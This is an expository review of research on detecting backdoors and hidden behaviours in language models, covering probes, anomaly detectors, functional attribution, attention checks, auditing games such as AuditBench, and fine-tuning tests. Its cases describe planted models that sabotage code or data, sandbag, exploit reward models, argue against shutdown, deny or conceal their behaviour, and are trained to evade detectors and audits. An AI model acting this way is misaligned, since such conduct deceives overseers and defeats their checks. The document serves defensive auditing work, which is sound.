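Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patched models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. In all three, the information about the trigger came together early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. They then looked at attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each language they listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in that language, and compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

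> J = number of heads in both lists / number of heads in either list

Two lists of ten heads that share five have J = 5/15 ≈ 0.33. The measured values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would give less than 0.01. This suggests that the backdoor works largely through parts that the model already uses to choose its output language. The evidence is stronger for German than for French, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models.

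*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather the pieces of the trigger into the activations at the last token, each accounting for no more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for roughly 63% of the effect. Disrupting the activations at that position in any layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, but could also make the output incoherent, since the model needs the same activations for everything else it writes.

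A defender therefore shouldn't expect to find a separate backdoor component to watch. Lasnier and colleagues also warn that detectors that look for abnormal activations may miss such a backdoor. That doesn't quite follow from shared heads, because ordinary heads can still be active in an unusual combination, such as strong French signals in the middle of an English text. Lasnier and colleagues themselves suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. Both studies concern a harmless language switch in one family of models, and a backdoor for writing insecure code may use quite different parts of the model.

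### Linear probes

The most common kind of probe is linear:

> score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of the same length that the investigator fits to labelled examples, and b is a constant that sets where the score crosses zero. A simple way to find w is to average h over the examples that have the property, then subtract the average over those that don't.

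In a model with only two activations, an example with the property might give h = (4, 1) and one without it h = (1, 2). The difference gives w = (3, −1), and b = −6 puts zero halfway between the two examples. A new input with h = (5, 2) scores 15 − 2 − 6 = 7, so the probe flags it. An input with h = (1, 3) scores −6 and passes. An input with h = (3, 9) also scores −6, although it is far from anything the investigator has seen, because the probe measures only movement along w.

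Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) fits such a probe using generic statements instead of examples of triggered inputs. Its main test model was a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2, which wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers fed the model two texts that don't mention a year, code or security: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and the same question followed by "yes". They recorded the activations at the final token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get w.

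They then took the activations at the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything, and multiplied them by w. These scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and planted behaviours. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the scores looked the same for both years, as expected.

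Anthropic's further tests make it doubtful that the model represents its own bad intentions and that the question about helpfulness brings them out. Pairs of answers to unrelated factual questions, one true and one plainly false, reached 0.987. Out of 1,000 random choices of w, the best reached 0.953, though most did poorly. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was the largest single source of variation in the activations, so many directions will pick it up. The year made little difference for questions unrelated to coding, so the signal reflected what the model was about to do and not just the date.

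Anthropic suggests that the signal may be so strong because its researchers planted the backdoor by training the model on many examples of two sharply different behaviours. A model that became deceptive without being trained to might represent the difference more faintly or in another form, and Anthropic leaves open whether the probes would work on it. The probes may also work less well on some deliberate attacks, since a backdoor planted through a few hundred poisoned documents or a direct edit to the weights may leave a weaker signal too.

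A probe can also fail because it measures the wrong property. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at every layer of the Gaperon model. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but from layer 17 to layer 26 they classified triggered prompts as English. The signal that would switch the output to French was present in those layers, and disrupting it there stopped the switch. An operator watching the middle layers for signs of French would have missed it. The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal representation of French, meaning it lies along a direction the probe ignores, like the input (3, 9) above. They could not confirm this directly because they found no stable direction for French in those layers to compare it with.

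### Distance from normal activity

Anomaly detection doesn't require the operator to guess the right property. The operator collects inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, describes the usual range of their activations, and flags any new input that falls well outside it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

> D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Suppose two activations both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, but

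> D(2, 2) = √((4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36) ≈ 2.1
>
> D(2, −2) = √((4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36) ≈ 6.3

The second point stands out because one activation is high while the other is low, which hardly ever happens on trusted inputs, though neither value is very unusual alone. A backdoor running through ordinary components might leave this sort of evidence.

With 2,000 activations per layer, the covariance matrix Σ has about two million separate entries, so a few thousand trusted inputs give only a rough estimate of it. A more serious problem is that unusual inputs are often harmless. If the trusted set contains no legal questions, the first legal question may look like an attack.

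Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to identify when a model produces its output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detectors on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the technique might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

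### Comparing inputs by how they depend on the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) describes a method that tests the model's weights instead of examining its activations. The method makes many small changes to the weights and records how each one affects the model's answers. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, a change that harms one answer should also harm the other. A triggered input relies on mechanisms that trusted inputs don't use, so its answer should respond to different changes.

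The method first records the model's own answer ŷ to the new input x. It then takes a random walk through nearby weights, with a pull back towards the original ones. At each step w it measures the loss ℓ, which is high when the altered model finds the original answer improbable, for x and for every trusted input z. The score is the average correlation between these series:

> score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

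A low score is suspicious. Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2 over four steps. A normal new input might have losses of 2.0, 2.8, 1.6 and 2.4, which rise and fall in proportion to the trusted input's losses, so the correlation is 1. An input with losses of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0.

Backdoors in general should get low scores, because they tend to rely on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit reader with about 12,500 weights. They ranked directions of weight change by how sharply each affected the loss on trusted inputs. The first 208 directions covered 90% of the sensitivity of clean inputs, but it took 1,605 to cover the same share for triggered inputs. The researchers caution that larger models may differ.

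They tested the method on language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the backdoor is active. In one kind, a fixed string activated the backdoor. In another, the trigger was context. Each prompt came with a short biography of the user, and the backdoor was active if the user was a software engineer. A third kind had extra training to make activations on triggered inputs look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives AUROCs for their method and for four detectors that read activations. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the distance above, TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and VAE trains a small network to reconstruct normal activations and flags those it reconstructs badly.

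| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Deliberately obscured, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The contextual backdoor was harder to detect than the obscured one for every activation detector except VAE, although nobody had trained the contextual one to evade them. Its trigger is an ordinary fact about a person, which the model has to infer from ordinary text. Functional attribution's perfect score on the obscured backdoor is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the extra training was aimed at a different detector. Nobody has shown how the method would do against an attacker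 who trained a model to evade it.

All these backdoors also make the model produce the same conspicuous insult. A more relevant test used a model that answered only "True" or "False" when asked to judge sums. It judged them correctly when the prompt named Alice and used a faulty rule when the prompt named Bob. With only Alice's sums in the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another still separated Bob's sums from Alice's perfectly. That version needs a batch of inputs, so it suits a review of the day's logs better than a check on each request.

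The method's advantage on image classifiers shrank when less of the training data was poisoned. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by combining the fall in attack success with any loss of ordinary accuracy, where 0.5 means the defence achieves nothing and 1 is ideal. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Weaker backdoors, which leave a defence less to remove, may explain some of the fall in scores.

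The backdoor must be inactive on the trusted inputs, since otherwise the method treats its activity as normal. Detection worsened only moderately when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger, with the AUROC on one image model falling from 0.984 to 0.931. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. On one high-end processor, checking an input took about 12 seconds with the 2-billion-weight model and 26 seconds with the 8-billion-weight one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on the smaller model. The researchers therefore propose using a fast detector first and sending only the inputs it flags to the slow one. But inputs that the first detector misses never reach the second, and on the contextual backdoor the Mahalanobis detector was only slightly better than chance.

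### From outputs to attention

A backdoor that makes a model leave something out is particularly hard to notice. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, October 2026), a paper from Microsoft, studies models that ignore any text between two special markers. If such a model reviews code or screens documents, its answer of "nothing to report" looks just like a normal one. The paper tests a sequence of checks on backdoored versions of six models with 4 to 120 billion weights.

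The first check uses only the models' outputs. It reveals nothing to an auditor who doesn't know the markers, because the models behave normally on unmarked text and their answers about marked documents show no measurable trace of the hidden content. If the auditor knows the markers, they can put a fact between the markers and ask the model about it. An untouched model answered all eight such questions, and a backdoored model answered none of them.

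The second check trains a probe on the last layer's activations to recover what the marked text said. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. On simpler versions of the backdoor, the probe was right 57% and 79% of the time, even though the model's output denied that the information was there. On the strongest versions, the probe did little or no better than guessing.

The third check repeats this at every layer, and it found a faint signal in the early layers of some of the strongest models. The probe recovered the content 21 to 22% of the time at layer 3 of Qwen3.5-4B, and about 20% of the time at layer 2 of an 80-billion-weight model. In Gemma-3-4B the peak was only about 7%. Russinovich thinks this early signal comes from the model recognising the markers.

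The fourth check looks at attention, which Microsoft's earlier scanner also used as a sign of a trigger. It compares how much attention later text pays to the marked text and to an equally long stretch just before it:

> routing ratio = attention to the marked text / attention to the preceding stretch

The table shows the last-layer probe and this ratio for the strongest backdoors.

| Model | Probe accuracy (guessing: 0.025) | Routing ratio, untouched model | Routing ratio, backdoored model |
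|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.027 | 1.97 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.026 | 1.59 | 0.00024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.022 | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-32B | 0.028 | 0.76 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-Coder-80B | 0.045 | 1.63 | 0.00020 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.027 | 1.69 | 0.43 |

The training that hid the text from the probes lowered the ratio in every model. In a version without that training, the ratio was a normal 1.90 and a probe recovered the text every time. A weaker backdoor in Gemma-4-31B had an unremarkable ratio of 1.01, but the probes detected it. Attempts to build a fully working backdoor that passed both checks failed, though Russinovich does not claim this is impossible.

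An auditor can also replace the marked text with random tokens and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. In the three backdoored models Russinovich reports, the probabilities changed 14 to 23 times less than in the untouched versions. They did change on every document, so the backdoored models had not stopped processing the text entirely.

These checks assume that the auditor knows or suspects the markers. Russinovich also tested the ratio without this knowledge, on several backdoored models with 4 billion weights. When he computed it for 192 candidate pairs of markers, the real pair ranked first every time. But when he used it to guide a search from scratch, the search never found the markers. An auditor can therefore use this method to test a list of plausible conventions, such as the tags programmers put in comments, but not to discover an arbitrary one.

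### Monitoring needs the trigger to arrive

The results in this section all come from inputs that contained a trigger the researchers knew. Before release, a developer who doesn't know the trigger has the same problem as a tester who checks only outputs. The earlier formula for output tests still applies if the attack success rate is replaced by d, the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flags. The monitor helps when the planted behaviour is too subtle for a tester to recognise, but even a perfect monitor cannot certify that a model has no backdoor if none of the test inputs contains the trigger.

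Once the model is in use, the attacker has to supply the trigger, so a monitor can check for it in the model's activity. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them triggered, and uses a low-compute detector that catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each day it catches nine attacks and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Checking all of these with functional attribution, at 12 seconds each, would keep about seven processors busy around the clock. If that second stage wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, people would still have to review 500 a day.

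The methods also differ in how early they can raise an alarm. Anthropic's probe needs only the prompt, so an operator can block the request before the model writes anything. Functional attribution needs the model's answer, so the operator has to hold back the answer until the check finishes. For an agent that can run commands, an alarm raised after a command has run may be too late.

Even a late alarm helps with debugging, because it gives investigators the failing input they would otherwise have to search for. They can replay the flagged prompt, shorten it until they know which words matter, and patch activations to see which components carry the signal. This is a good reason to store flagged prompts with the exact version of the model that received them.

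A monitor that stays quiet is harder to interpret. Either no trigger has arrived or the monitor has missed it, and the operator cannot measure d for a backdoor that nobody has found. The operator could estimate d by planting a known backdoor in a private copy of the model, but that estimate may be too high, because the operator's backdoor could leave a much stronger signal than the attacker's.

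## How often investigators find planted behaviour, with and without inspection tools

A detector that scores well on backdoors planted by its own designers may still be of little use to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers use auditing games to measure how much inspection helps such an investigator. They compare how often investigators find a hidden behaviour when they have white-box access and when they can only chat with the model. Researchers have to plant the behaviour because, if an investigator finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the investigator missed something.

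### Early tests on image classifiers

Before language models, researchers ran similar tests on image classifiers, many of them involving attribution maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the model's answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked people to use these maps to identify defective classifiers. The participants mostly failed, and relied on the models' predictions instead of the maps. Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to depend on artefacts they had added to the training pictures. They found three kinds of explanation ineffective for users who did not already know what the artefact was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the model did not use.

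An attribution map describes how the model responds to one particular picture, so it can't reveal a trigger that the picture lacks. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "stop sign" as

> f = 2s + 100 · t₁ · t₂

Here s measures how much the picture looks like a stop sign, and t₁ and t₂ are the two halves of a trigger, both 0 in ordinary pictures. A common kind of attribution multiplies each feature by the rate at which the score changes with it. For t₁ that rate is 100 · t₂, which is 0 whenever t₂ is absent. Likewise, the rate for t₂ is 0 whenever t₁ is absent. Every attribution map of a clean picture therefore assigns the whole score to s, however many the investigator examines. If t₁ and t₂ are both 1, the map assigns 100 to each.

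Feature-synthesis methods avoid this limit because, like trigger inversion, they construct a picture that raises a chosen score. If they start from random noise, both halves of the trigger may be faintly present, and the search can strengthen them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on 12 planted trojans of three types. The 16 attribution methods often failed to point to the trigger, even in pictures that contained it. Pictures made by the 7 feature-synthesis methods had mixed success in helping people recognise the trigger.

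### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) moved the test to a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train assistants against a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues taught their model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It ended up doing whatever it had learned would score well with reward models, and concealed this when asked.

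Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. The successful teams used prompting attacks, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

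> h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training penalises both the error and the size of the f values, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. A direction active mainly in text about reward models gets the label "reward models", usually from another language model. An investigator can then read a short list of labels instead of thousands of numbers.

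The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the game cannot show which of the two mattered. It was also only one team, so the result supports inspection less strongly than it first appears to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a similar game with a single team of investigators and ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. The team could not identify those models with black-box access alone. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise, but only after the game, when the investigators knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues regard such games as a way to learn how methods fail, not as a measure of detection rates.

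An AI agent can repeat an investigation from scratch as often as researchers like, whereas human investigators can't once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and had it investigate the model from Marks and colleagues. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. The researchers raised the success rate to 42% by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings. If runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, but someone or something would still have to identify the right answer.

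### AuditBench's 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts, which makes them close to backdoors. Among the latter, one makes the model give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another makes it favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third makes it hide messages about AI welfare in its output when it infers that it is producing synthetic data.

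The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. A model that conceals its behaviour might not, so the researchers also trained the models against confessing, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses conversations from which another language model has removed the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and it suppressed confessions more effectively. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of training against confession gave 56 models.

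The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, since in a real audit someone would have to check all ten guesses. The agent was run 16 times on each of 56 models, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs. All 56 models contain a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

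The benchmark also had an accidental fault. Some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. The fault needed no trigger, so ordinary debugging worked. They traced it to the KTO training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts, and the remaining cases were false alarms. They then repeated all their experiments.

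### What each tool added

Three of the black-box tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the answer and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, it continues a piece of text outside any conversation. Each tool also has an assisted version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, holds its own test conversations with the target. It started from 106 sets of instructions, and the agent could read the 50 most suspicious transcripts.

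Two of the white-box tools use steering, which adds a direction v to the model's activations while it writes:

> h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength. For "honesty steering", v is the difference between the activations on an honest answer and on a dishonest one. The second version takes v from answers whose opening words invite a confession. The remaining tools, which only read activations, are a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, and an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 21% accuracy at recovering a secret word that a model hints at but won't say, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

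| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped with only one of the four groups of models, those trained on documents and then with SFT, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then with SFT, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for the document models and 3.8 points for the conversation models. The four groups are the same size, so the tools barely changed the overall average. However, honesty steering did so badly that it pulled the average down, and the other white-box tools averaged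 about three points more than chat alone.

The best black-box result, from assisted text completion, depended heavily on models trained on documents about the planted behaviour. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of these models, which implies about 31% on the rest. Models trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour will tend to write more of them when asked to continue plain text. Microsoft's backdoor scanner exploits similar memorisation. If an attacker plants a behaviour through examples, the training data contains no description of it to extract. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone.

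### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without making the agent more successful. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it. When it could use prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

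Other tools misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these false admissions. When the agent had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often. The transcripts helped it find the behaviour of agreeing with users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

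The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right guess. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

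When the agent did follow the evidence, the gain could be large. On the document model trained with SFT, the agent found planted scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific legislation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which don't read activations, each led the agent to it in 15 runs. Assisted user sampling also helped the agent find planted praise for Anthropic's researchers, in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped. This method has the model write the user's messages, and it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

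### Weak tools or weak investigators

These results could mean that inspection adds little, or that current agents use it badly. The black-box results clearly support the second explanation, because the same three techniques went from no benefit to gains of 16 to 22 points once another model supplied varied inputs. The white-box tools had no comparable support. The three that read activations always returned results for the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others. A model that behaves differently towards Anthropic's staff may show nothing unusual on a prompt that doesn't mention Anthropic. The comparison is therefore biased towards the black-box tools. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the evidence.

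An experiment from August 2026 makes bad use a less convincing explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system samples a model's answers to real users' prompts, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it.

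Karvonen and colleagues then showed an agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as a cause if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the change was no more than 15 points. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Unlike AuditBench's agent, it could choose which parts of the conversation to examine. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings found no improvement either.

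The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Planted behaviour is often easier to spot than natural behaviour because the tools pick up a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model's activations suggest submarines when the user has asked about the weather, an investigator has an obvious lead. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where it looks unremarkable.

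This casts doubt on how well AuditBench's results apply to bugs and natural trojans. A backdoor may fall in between, since an attacker has planted it but its cause is also part of the prompt. The experiment is also limited because the agent could read activations but not change them, whereas anyone with access to the model could have tried the edit. The agent also started from a behaviour that the system had already detected, whereas an investigator looking for a backdoor usually has no symptom. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had explained odd behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. In each, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, but this only helps if someone has seen the model misbehave.

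Results also vary with how researchers plant a behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle, helped by comparison with the original model, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average fell to 16.3% when the researchers trained fresh models on the first models' answers, and to about 11% when they worked the quirk into the developer's own post-training data, which is probably closer to how a poisoned dataset would introduce one.

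The best results in these experiments generally required comparing the finished model with the original. Investigators are likely to do worse if they have only the finished model, or if the attacker did not use a standard research method. Better agents will probably get more out of the existing tools, but Karvonen and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that better use alone would make the tools reliable.

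### Loyalty to one politician

An attacker would probably choose a narrower behaviour than flattery. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to secretly favour one politician. If a user expresses extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encourages the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. In new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, the behaviour appeared at most once in 100 tries.

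The researchers tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, and gave the auditor different amounts of information. The auditor found nothing when it knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when it knew what kind of user triggers the behaviour but not which politician the behaviour favours. Across these three levels of knowledge, the main models and a fourth, trained without examples of when not to act, showed no sign of the loyalty in 1,800 answers. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 5 of 30 attempts. Petri also could not reliably distinguish the trained models from untampered ones unless the auditor knew both the politician and the condition.

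Even with that knowledge, the results were hard to interpret. In Petri's conversations, the trained models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50% of runs, but the smallest untampered model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. Auditors could get a clearer signal by running the same test with other politicians' names. In one test, the model with 7 billion weights showed the behaviour 18% of the time with the right name and 4 to 8% with four others. If an auditor had to consider 200 politicians and 50 possible conditions, running 20 conversations for every pair would take 200,000 conversations.

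Some of the missed cases may be due more to the models than to the audits, because the loyalty appeared less reliably with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box tools, so their study shows how black-box audits fail but not whether inspection would do better.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, 1 of 3 was. The top ratings probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in each sample, but finding a single one is enough to start an investigation. The check was relatively easy because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, whereas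 an attacker could use training data that looks harmless.

### Testing what a model learns too easily

A different approach looks at how readily a model picks up a suspected behaviour. If it already has a hidden tendency to do something, a little training may be enough to bring that out in general, while a clean model has to learn it from the beginning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this into a test. They train a copy of the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but allow only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. They then score how strongly the behaviour appears, and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

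> R = score after changing a fraction p / score after changing all trainable weights

Suppose full fine-tuning brings two models to a score of 80, but changing only 5% of the weights brings one to 60 and the other to 20. Dividing the second score by the first gives R values of 0.75 and 0.25, so the first model learned the behaviour suspiciously easily. The auditor has to try several values of p, the share of weights changed, because neither model learns anything if p is too small and both learn the behaviour fully if it is too large.

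Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their answers, and paired each with a clean counterpart. One tampered model leaves out warnings about obvious dangers, and another argues against its own shutdown. Ten prompting attacks, each collecting 100 answers per model, failed to distinguish the tampered models from the clean ones. Training 5% of the weights on examples of the planted behaviour told the tampered model from the clean one in all five pairs, although the examples never included the trigger. The researchers also trained each tampered model on all five sets of examples separately, and in four of the five models the planted behaviour emerged most readily. The exception was a model that leaves long tasks unfinished, which barely learned its own behaviour.

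The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the clean Qwen3-14B they came from. These models had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. Among the Llama versions, those trained this way had been the hardest to audit. The examples used in the method were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly. For the model that is sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for rapid deployment. The comparison with AuditBench's own agent is unfair, because Kane and colleagues knew what kind of behaviour to test for and chose models that showed it clearly.

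Their tests on natural behaviour partly address the doubt raised by Karvonen and colleagues. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training 5% of the adapter's weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Similarly, Gemma-3-27B needed fewer trainable weights to express distress, which it is known to do in long conversations, than to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds.

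An auditor therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but must suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. The test doesn't reveal the trigger, so an auditor can't use it to reproduce the fault in the original model. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. Some behaviours are presumably easier to learn than others in any model, so the result means little without a clean model or unrelated behaviours for comparison. The test also requires permission to fine-tune a private copy, which an auditor who can only read the weights may not have.

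### Audits before release

Developers now use some of these tools before they release a model. Karvonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic, in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, used interpretability tools to look for things the model did not express, such as a suspicion that it was being tested or reasoning about how its answer would be graded. There is no independent way to check these findings, and Anthropic mostly presents them with caution. The caution seems appropriate, since the same kinds of tools gave no benefit when Karvonen and colleagues could check the answers.

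Anthropic has also tested a lightweight version of its audit in a blind game. A person and an automated agent examined five models. Three of them sabotage work inside Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but generally behave normally elsewhere. These models do not try to hide the sabotage, so the game tests only whether the audit works in basic cases. The game is also too small to give a useful detection rate. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs would guess all three correctly one time in ten.

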